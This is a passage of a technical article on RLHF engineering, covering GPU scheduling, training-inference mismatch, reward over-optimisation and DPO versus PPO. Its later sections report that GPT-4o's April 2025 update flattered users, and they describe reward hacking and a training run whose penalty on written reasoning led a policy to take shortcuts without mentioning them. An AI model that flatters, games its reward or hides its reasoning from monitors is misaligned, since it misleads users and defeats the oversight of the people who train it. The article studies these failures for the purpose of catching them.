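Generation takes up a much larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the computation. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read every parameter from memory. An Nvidia A100 takes about 7 milliseconds to read 14 GB of parameters, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle while it does so. In training, the GPU processes all the tokens of an answer at once, so it can use one reading of the parameters for hundreds of tokens. Generating many answers at once also lets the GPU use each reading for many tokens, but each answer needs memory for its cache.

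The share of time spent generating also depends on the software and the task. On the same 7-billion-parameter job, DeepSpeed-Chat spent 69 per cent of the step generating, even after Hu and colleagues had tuned it. For agents that write code and run tools, *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of 70 to over 90 per cent. The slowest tenth of requests can take up to half of the generation time.

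The software has to rearrange the weights as well as copy them at every step, because training and generation work best with the model divided differently. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter policy runs on eight GPUs. Training may split it into eight parts, while generation is faster with four complete copies, each split into two. In their tests, splitting the policy into two parts instead of eight cut generation time by 60 per cent. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, rearranging the weights means moving 140 GB, which took up to 36 per cent of the step time in an earlier system with separate GPUs for the two stages.

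### Sharing GPUs or separating the models

The four models can run one at a time on the same GPUs, or each can have its own. Models on separate GPUs can run at the same time, but the reward model can't score a response until the policy has generated it, so some GPUs sit idle.

Sheng and colleagues compared the layouts within one framework, so only the layout differed. With 16 to 64 GPUs, sharing the GPUs among all the models was fastest. With 96 GPUs, it was faster to put the policy and reference models on one half and the value and reward models on the other. For 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, full separation was fastest, with 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 for each of the others. The batch size was the same throughout, so when the models shared a large cluster, each GPU had little work and spent more of its time communicating.

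Hu and colleagues credit part of OpenRLHF's speed on clusters of only 16 and 32 GPUs to running the models on separate GPUs. But OpenRLHF also used vLLM, a much faster program for generating text, so their comparison with DeepSpeed-Chat doesn't isolate the effect of placement. The best layout depends on the size of the models and the cluster, so finding it by hand would be new work for each task. HybridFlow includes a program that searches for it in at most half an hour.

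### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In synchronous training, learning starts only after the last answer is scored. Kang and colleagues used four GPUs for generation and four for training, and found that the training GPUs were idle for 49.5 per cent of each step. Asynchronous training reduces this idle time by generating the next batch while the policy learns from the previous one. Generation can't read weights that training is changing, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes an extra copy of the policy's weights in its memory model.

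The answers also become stale, meaning that they come from an older version of the policy. Lambert considers slight staleness usually harmless, but *KnitTrans* (2026) found a lower average reward in a system with separate GPUs for generation and training than in one with shared GPUs. Both systems had the same controls on staleness, but the one with separate GPUs used answers about one version older. Answers become staler while they are being generated and while they wait in a queue, so *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tracks the two delays separately and rejects some finished answers before training.

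Developers of full-scale models accept this complexity. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system that replaces the generating model's weights while answers are half written, so one answer can come from several versions of the policy. Training skips tokens from versions that are too old and keeps the rest of the answer, because long answers take a lot of computation to replace. But according to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), mainstream RLHF frameworks still run synchronously on shared GPUs.

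ThunderSync reduces the waiting without using stale answers. Under GRPO, the size of an answer's update depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group, which seems to require waiting for the whole group. But the update for a group of $m$ answers can be rearranged as

$$g = \frac{1}{m(\sigma+\epsilon)}\Big(\sum_i r_i H_i \;-\; \mu\sum_i H_i\Big)$$

where $r_i$ is an answer's reward, $H_i$ is the gradient that would make that answer more likely, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Computing $H_i$ is the expensive part, and it needs only the answer itself. The software therefore computes it as soon as the answer's reward arrives, adds it to both sums, and fills in $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at the end.

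On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, a policy trained this way solved 74 per cent of tasks within three attempts after 121 GPU-hours, compared with 234 for synchronous training. With a budget of 128 GPU-hours, it also beat one-step asynchronous training by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points across two benchmarks and two training methods. The method makes one update per batch, whereas PPO often makes several, and the stored gradients would be out of date after the first.

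### What the frameworks solved

DeepSpeed-Chat, which Microsoft released in 2023, put the whole InstructGPT pipeline into one script. Its main technical contribution was an engine that switches the policy between training and generation layouts. On a server with eight GPUs, it ran the reinforcement learning stage 6 to 19 times as fast as Colossal-AI, an earlier system, and 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as ordinary Hugging Face code.

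The framework was fast but not as adaptable. Its engine supported a limited range of model designs, and Hu and colleagues had to fix bugs before it worked with Llama 2. Frameworks of that generation also mixed the code for calculation with the code for communication between GPUs, so a researcher who wanted to add a model or change the order of operations had to edit the programs of all the models affected.

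HybridFlow, whose open-source version is called verl, uses one central program to control when each model runs and what it passes on, while each model has its own programs for the distributed calculation. This separation means a new algorithm takes a few lines in the central program. A team can keep the distributed system when it changes its prompts, reward model or even its algorithm, which is good evidence that RLHF engineering is not always task-specific.

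Later researchers have relied on this. *Stale but Stable* (2026) studied stale answers by using an existing framework, slime, to run generation and training on separate GPUs, with an adjustable interval between weight copies.

Reported speed-ups have become smaller. *ReFlow* (2026), one of the newest systems, reuses some earlier answers and moves GPUs between tasks as the workload changes. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects figures for several others, including AsyncFlow.

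| Framework | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | 1.8–2.5 times |
| HybridFlow, running PPO | DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.7 times on average |
| HybridFlow, running PPO | OpenRLHF | 3.3 times on average |
| HybridFlow, running PPO | NeMo-Aligner | 12.5 times on average |
| AsyncFlow | Its own baselines | 1.6 times on average |
| *ReFlow*, on reasoning tasks | Several baselines | 1.2–2.1 times |

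These figures can't be multiplied together, since each team used different models and hardware and compared against different systems. HybridFlow's largest gain, 20.6 times, was over NeMo-Aligner, which generated text without a cache. Still, the decline in gains makes sense, because the early frameworks removed gross inefficiencies, while the newer ones mostly reduce idle time. If GPUs are idle for half of a step, removing all the waiting can at most double the speed. *ReFlow*'s speedups were also smaller on larger models, at most 1.6 times for 32 billion parameters.

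### The same weights, different probabilities

Much of the speed comes from running the policy in two different programs, using an inference engine such as vLLM to generate text and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron to update its weights. Even with the same weights, the two engines assign different probabilities to the same tokens, because they add numbers in different orders and round the results.

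Most developers train in BF16 (bfloat16), whose rounding also caused trouble in very small models. Rounding means that the order of additions can change the result. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. A language model performs billions of additions per token, and even a change in batch size can alter their order.

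Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for which the inference engine chose "that" after "The problem states", while the training engine ranked a colon and a line break first. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that one such token could ruin a sequence. In its runs, the inference engine sometimes gave a token a probability above 0.4 when the training engine gave it about 0.01, while the two engines' probabilities for the other tokens in the same answer differed by around 0.001.

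Small differences also bias the update. Suppose the policy can answer "yes" or "no", and both earn a reward of 1, so the update should favour neither. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.50, but the inference engine gives "yes" 0.52. If both engines gave 0.50, the updates towards "yes" and towards "no" would cancel out on average. Because "yes" is sampled 52% of the time instead, the average update makes it more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.02. With a reward of −1 for both answers, the average update would make "yes" less likely.

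*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this effect drift. Subtracting each prompt's average reward does not remove it, because partway through a good answer the expected reward is still above that average.

Researchers built VeXact to test whether the mismatch alone can make training collapse. VeXact is an inference engine that uses the training engine's code, fixes the order of every addition and matches the training engine's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the average training reward reached 0.574, started to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. With VeXact, it rose to 0.753. The inference engine was the only difference between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the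 collapse.

The mismatch arises before the answers are scored, so replacing the experiment's answer-checking program with a learned reward would not prevent it. The vLLM run went well for its first 280 steps, so a short RLHF stage might finish before the damage appears.

The effect is worse in mixture-of-experts models, such as the one in that experiment. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding difference can change which experts the router picks, so the token passes through different parameters. One remedy is to record which experts the inference engine used and make the training engine use the same ones.

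### Correcting the mismatch or removing it

The standard correction is to multiply each token's update by an importance weight, which is the training engine's probability for that token divided by the inference engine's. In the example above, "yes" gets a weight of 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96, and "no" gets 0.50/0.48, or about 1.04, which exactly restores the balance.

When the inference engine gave a token a far lower probability than the training engine did, the token's weight can be so large that a few such tokens dominate the update. Most methods therefore cap the weight, often at 2 or 3, or drop the token, which introduces some bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed cap mainly affects tokens the model is unsure about, because the same numerical disagreement changes the ratio between the two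 engines' probabilities more for those tokens. They instead use a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability and $\lambda$ is a setting. This cap is lower for tokens the model is confident about, and it gave the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, object that such corrections leave the cause of the mismatch in place. They estimate that the extra calculation adds about 25 per cent to the computation needed for training. Even with the corrections, training does not quite optimise the model for the inference engine that will run it.

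They propose going back to FP16, an older 16-bit format that represents numbers eight times as finely. In FP16, the sum from the earlier example comes to about 1.0059 in either order. Over whole answers, they found the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than with BF16.

Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved 20 to 80 per cent of the time, so a sound training method should eventually teach the model to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, uncorrected GRPO peaked at 73 per cent in one framework and 84 per cent in another before collapsing. Capping the weight of each token delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent. Weighting whole answers and dropping those with extreme weights kept training stable but slow, and the model reached 95 per cent. In FP16, a basic algorithm reached 99 per cent, and the differences between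 algorithms almost disappeared.

Switching to FP16, a change of a few lines, may therefore help many teams more than a new algorithm would. But FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000, while BF16 goes as high as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Training code has to rescale gradients to keep them in FP16's range, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models might still exceed it.

FP16 also doesn't fix stale weights. Li and colleagues compared the two sources of mismatch using a model of 0.6 billion parameters and an arithmetic puzzle. Without either mismatch, training reached 46.5 per cent accuracy after 40 steps. When the inference engine used 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise, subtracting the drift was enough to reach 46.5 per cent again. When the engine instead kept its original weights for all 40 steps, the same correction reached only 12.2 per cent, and adding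 importance weights raised this to 32.0 per cent.

Their explanation is that rounding differences stay about the same size during training, while the gap from stale weights grows with every update, and the errors it causes make the next update worse. The model was tiny and the runs were short, but the result suggests that a team switching from synchronous to asynchronous training may have to change its correction too.

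### Reproducing failures on a smaller model

Failures like these can take hundreds of steps to appear, and repeating the run to find the cause costs as much as the original. In August 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei published a cheaper method in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*. They based it on failures they had seen while training on Huawei's Ascend processors, including weights that did not copy correctly, imprecise calculations and tokens sent to the wrong experts.

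The method makes a proxy, a smaller version of the model, by deleting most of its experts. It measures how similar any two experts are based on how the router selects them, how often they process the same tokens, and what kind of input they receive. It then groups similar experts and keeps the most frequently used one from each group. The rest of the model stays the same, and the proxy needs no further training before use.

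| | Experts per layer | Processors | Time per step | Processor-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 128 | 16 | 129 s | 0.573 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, proxy | 48 | 8 | 115 s | 0.255 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, original | 256 | 512 | 50 min | 426.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, proxy | 16 | 64 | 12 min | 12.8 |

For DeepSeek-V3.2, a step on the proxy costs 33 times less. The proxy is also much weaker, solving 58.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems where the original solved 95 per cent. It can be weaker because it only has to go wrong in the same way as the original. But it needs some ability, since a policy that never earns a reward learns nothing. A model made by keeping 16 experts at random solved only 3 per cent of the problems.

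Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced two faults in both the original model and the proxy. The first reduced the precision of a number that the inference engine used to calculate its log-probabilities. In both models, the gap between the two engines' log-probabilities shifted and the KL divergence rose. The second fault switched off the policy's updates while everything else kept running, and the reward stopped improving in both models. The changes differed in size between the models, so the researchers count a failure as reproduced if the same measurements move in the same direction over a similar period.

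Two faults are a small sample, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They demonstrated the precision fault on the Qwen proxy, which saves 55 per cent, but not on the DeepSeek-V3.2 proxy, which has a 33-fold saving. Keeping the most frequently used experts also reproduced that fault, so the three measures of similarity matter more for preserving ability than for detecting this kind of error. The method does not apply to models without experts, and a fault that arises only when 512 processors communicate may not appear on 64. The method is most useful for checking a suspected cause or a proposed fix before paying for another full-size run.

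## Finding out when training has gone wrong

A policy that has stopped learning is easy to notice because its reward stops rising. A run in which the reward rises while the answers get worse is harder to notice. Two of the small policies that Huang and colleagues trained ended up writing summaries without spaces, yet both earned more reward than the two that worked. A reward model imitates annotators' choices on the kinds of answer they saw, so it can misjudge other kinds. A higher score can therefore mean a better answer or a misjudged one, and the training program has no other measure of quality.

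### How far to trust the reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the reward model's score diverged from the quality of the answers. Measuring quality with people would have taken a great many judgements, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. On 90 per cent of those labels they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty. The researchers could check the gold score of any answer, but only the proxy's score affected the training.

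The proxy's score kept rising as training went on. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and it fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence between the policy and its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the results, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement at the start, and a larger $\beta$ means that over-optimisation sets in sooner.

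The peak is where the slope is zero. By the product rule, the slope is $(\alpha - \beta\log d) - \beta$, so the peak lies at

$$\log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of $\beta d$. The gold score returns to its starting value at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. At that point $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The table gives these quantities for $\alpha = 0.8$ and two values of $\beta$, all invented.

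| KL divergence | Gold score with β = 0.30 | Gold score with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| 28 | 1.59 (peak) | 2.03 |
| 81 | 1.27 | 2.26 (peak) |
| 207 | 0 | 1.92 |

With $\beta$ at 0.30, the policy's gain peaks at a KL divergence of 28. A team that trains on to 81 loses a fifth of that gain, and a team that goes past 207 ends up with a worse policy than it started with. Lowering $\beta$ by a sixth makes the peak 42 per cent higher and moves it to almost three times the KL divergence. Larger proxies had this kind of effect in the experiment, because $\alpha$ hardly changed with their size while $\beta$ shrank.

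Simple random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as the gold score. Half of every gain in the proxy's score would then be real, so the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy's score and never fall. The proxy's errors must therefore have some other pattern. Probably the policy reaches unusual answers that the proxy consistently overrates.

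In these experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so a team that enlarges its policy may be able to keep its stopping point. Changing the reward model or the optimisation method does move the peak. Picking the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 10, while PPO moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, whereas making four passes over the same ones did not.

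Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

A gold model is more consistent than people are, so the constants may not hold for human judges. But Stiennon and colleagues had already seen quality rise and then fall when people judged the summaries, so the pattern is not limited to gold models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that have no separate reward model. It found the same rise and fall, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The 2026 paper also cites work in which teams reduced the damage by combining several reward models or by lowering scores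 that rest on little evidence.

Aouad and colleagues themselves took up a question that the 2022 experiment had left open, which is how the stopping point depends on the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the team allows. Allowing much more than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ by 25 per cent and its square root by 12 per cent. A team that pays for ten times as many labels can therefore train a little further and expect roughly an eighth more improvement. The absolute budgets won't carry over to PPO, because the tests used best-of-N sampling and a direct reweighting of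 the starting model's answers, which use up less KL divergence.

### A reversed sign

Over-optimisation can happen even when the code is correct. Ziegler and colleagues, however, introduced a bug while reorganising their code that reversed both the reward and the KL penalty. With career answers A and B at 1.3 and 0.3, a program with a reversed reward would treat the scores as −1.3 and −0.3 and push the policy towards B.

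Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot. The total reward is the score minus a penalty for moving away from normal English. The text may have stayed fluent because the penalty was reversed twice, once as part of the total and once separately, so it still discouraged the policy from moving away from normal English.

A graph of the reversed reward would have risen just as it does in a healthy run. Nobody had been awake to read the output, so the researchers suggested letting any annotator halt a run that was going wrong, an idea taken from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line. An automatic test would also catch this bug. Before each run, the program would score one answer known to be good and one known to be bad, and would not start training if the bad one scored higher.

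### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and a few days later it gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

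OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

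An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 1.00 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.75, so training favours frankness. On users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the frank answer scores 0.20 and the flattering one 0.90. If these ratings now make up 30 per cent of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the frank answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one about 0.80. Training now favours flattery, although neither signal has changed and the main one still has more than twice the weight.

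The update passed OpenAI's tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their opinion. It released the model because users had reacted well.

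Staff spent the two days after the release watching usage and feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

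This failure differs from the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where anyone with access to the gold score would have seen it fall. OpenAI had its users' own judgements, which were favourable. But users had reacted to individual answers, while OpenAI also cared about the effect of many such answers over time. Collecting more reactions of the same kind would only have made the company more confident in the update.

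### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more advanced model while that model was being trained. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting the shortcuts.

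The method depends on leaving the reasoning out of the reward. Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. A policy can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts, or by taking them without writing about them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures. Over the run, features of the solutions that are typical of hacking became 26 per cent more common, but words associated with hacking became 61 per cent rarer, so a team that tracked only those words would have thought the problem was disappearing. The share of shortcuts that the policy left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

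Google found this by going back to an existing run and examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty, the use of hacking-related words stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model.

OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had made the same kind of mistake in training some of its released models. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An accidental penalty therefore doesn't always do visible damage, and Google's figures come from one run.

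### The checks that teams run

None of the usual checks would have caught all three failures. The checks also differ in how much of the work a team can reuse when it moves to a new model or goal.

| Check | What a team can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs of reward, KL divergence and answer length | The logging code | The stopping point, for each reward model and method |
| Comparisons by people, on prompts kept out of training | The rating website and the prompts | The judgements, for each policy, and the guidelines, if the goal changes |
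| Behavioural tests | Each test, once someone has written it | New prompts and a scoring rule for each new behaviour |
| Reading samples | The software for displaying them | The reading, for each run |
| Staged release | The system for switching users between versions | The choice of what to measure |

Graphs take almost no effort to make, and a sudden jump in answer length is a useful warning because reward models tend to give long answers higher scores. The KL divergence is a rougher guide. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move far from its starting point without affecting its quality, and that a small change in the right place can alter its behaviour a great deal. A low KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that a policy is sound.

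Human comparisons are the closest thing to a gold score. A team can save the policy at intervals and ask people to compare each version's answers with the starting model's. To tell a win rate of 55 per cent from an even split, it needs about 400 judgements per version, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Ten versions take 4,000 judgements, or about 11,000 if the team wants to detect a win rate of 53 per cent. Gao and colleagues used a gold model because human comparisons take so many judgements. The exact stopping point matters little, though. In the invented example with $\beta$ at 0.30, stopping at a third of the best KL divergence still gives 89 per cent of the possible gain, so a team that can't afford to find the peak does better to stop early.

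A behavioural test takes more thought than computation. To test for sycophancy, a team might give the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the two assessments. Somebody has to collect essays of known quality and decide how much kinder the model may be about the user's own work. A company that sells tutoring may want a different limit from one that sells an editing tool. Other behaviours, such as excessive refusals, need their own prompts and limits. A team has to do most of this work only once for each behaviour, so a company that has trained many models accumulates a large collection of tests.

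Reading samples is the least systematic of these checks, yet the only pre-release warning about GPT-4o came from people who had talked to it. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know its rules for behaviour well and whose work involves judgement and taste. Software libraries don't provide this expertise. In the reversed-sign run, by contrast, any annotator could have recognised the output as bad.

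A staged release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone looks beyond approval ratings. OpenAI's A/B test was a staged release, and its results wrongly favored the new model. Wider use revealed the problem within days, but only after it had affected users of ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Whether better tools make these failures routine

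Failures like these are arguably becoming ordinary faults with known fixes. Any team can add a test for a reversed sign. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model within days and can run its new tests on every later model. A program can also check which text the reward depends on, and OpenAI used a new automated system to find its own accidental grading. Larger reward models also help, since they delayed over-optimisation in the 2022 experiment.

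Progress on reward models is slow in other respects. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in labels brings a smaller relative gain than the one before. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features, including flattery, had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward what people slightly disliked. Retraining on corrected examples reduced the average error in the models' preference rates by only 6.9 per cent, even though the researchers had already identified the bias.

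Reward models can also fail in little-studied ways. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one domain, and its preferences reversed in seven others. The effect was like that of the 2019 bug, but the cause was in the data, so testing the code would not reveal it. A team that checked only the domain it had changed would underestimate the damage, but a reversal that broad should be easy to detect with a varied set of held-out comparisons.

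The outlook is worse for monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make such monitoring less reliable. The first, solving problems without writing the reasoning down, improves as base models get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can strengthen the second, which is control over what the written reasoning contains. The researchers call these imperfect measures but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale up. A team that relies on this check may need to replace it for later models.

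The claim that monitoring makes failures routine to deal with is thus most convincing for mechanical errors, such as a reversed sign or a grader that reads the wrong text. It is weaker for unwanted behaviour, because the tools work only on behaviour that someone has decided to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to calculate which training pressures make a given trait more common, which people have mostly debated qualitatively. A team using this method still has to choose the trait. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but it was not on the list of things to test.

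## Methods that remove parts of the pipeline

The classic pipeline runs four models, generates text during training and relies on paid people to judge answers. Since 2022, researchers have proposed methods that do without one or more of these. These methods eliminate some of the work but shift some of it to other parts of the project.

### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train the policy on preference comparisons with a supervised loss. Their method, DPO, uses no reward model or value model, and the policy generates no answers during training.

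The derivation starts from the formula given earlier for the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective. With the scaling term written out, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ adds up $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible answer, so that the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the objective for one prompt becomes

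$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does better.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. The next step avoids this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

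The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

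Suppose career answers A and B are 100 tokens long, the annotator chose A, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the logarithms of both probability ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training then makes each token of A 5 per cent more probable and each token of B 5 per cent less probable. The logarithms become about 4.9 and −5.1, and multiplying their difference of 10 by $\beta$ gives 1. The policy now implies a 73 per cent chance that an annotator prefers A, and the loss is 0.31. The calculation uses only the two stored answers and their probabilities under the two models.

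Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit posts from the OpenAI summarisation project, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. The researchers had hardly tuned $\beta$. Their evidence on dialogue was weaker, because the PPO model they downloaded did no better than its base model, and they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

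### DPO against PPO in 2024

DPO soon led many academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) investigated this discrepancy and found that a policy can minimize the DPO loss by favouring answers outside the preference data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two 50 per cent of the time each and never gives the third, and annotators prefer the first to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10 per cent of the time, the third 90 per cent and the second never reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the two answers in the data. Under the RLHF objective, the same policy would incur an infinite KL penalty.

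The problem also appeared with real data. Xu and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned on general instructions, which gave safe answers 42 per cent of the time. Training it on safety comparisons raised that figure to 99.5 per cent with PPO and 55 per cent with DPO. DPO did better as the researchers brought the model and the data closer together. Fine-tuning on safe answers before DPO raised its figure to 72 per cent, and dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 81 per cent. Also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 96 per cent but made the answers less helpful. Four rounds of training on new answers labelled by a reward model gave 99.9 per cent, though the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

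The difference was largest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. PPO raised the pass rate of a 34-billion-parameter model from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while DPO lowered it to zero, and the model wrote meaningless code. The comparison favoured PPO, which ran tests on the model's own programs while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect ones. But an iterative version of DPO that also ran tests on fresh programs reached only 3.2 per cent.

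PPO achieved these results with the kind of tuning that DPO was meant to avoid. On introductory problems from another programming test, PPO with batches of 64 lowered the pass rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent, so a team without time to tune it would have done better to skip PPO. Whitening the advantages brought the pass rate back to 38.1 per cent, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4.

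In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five datasets. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

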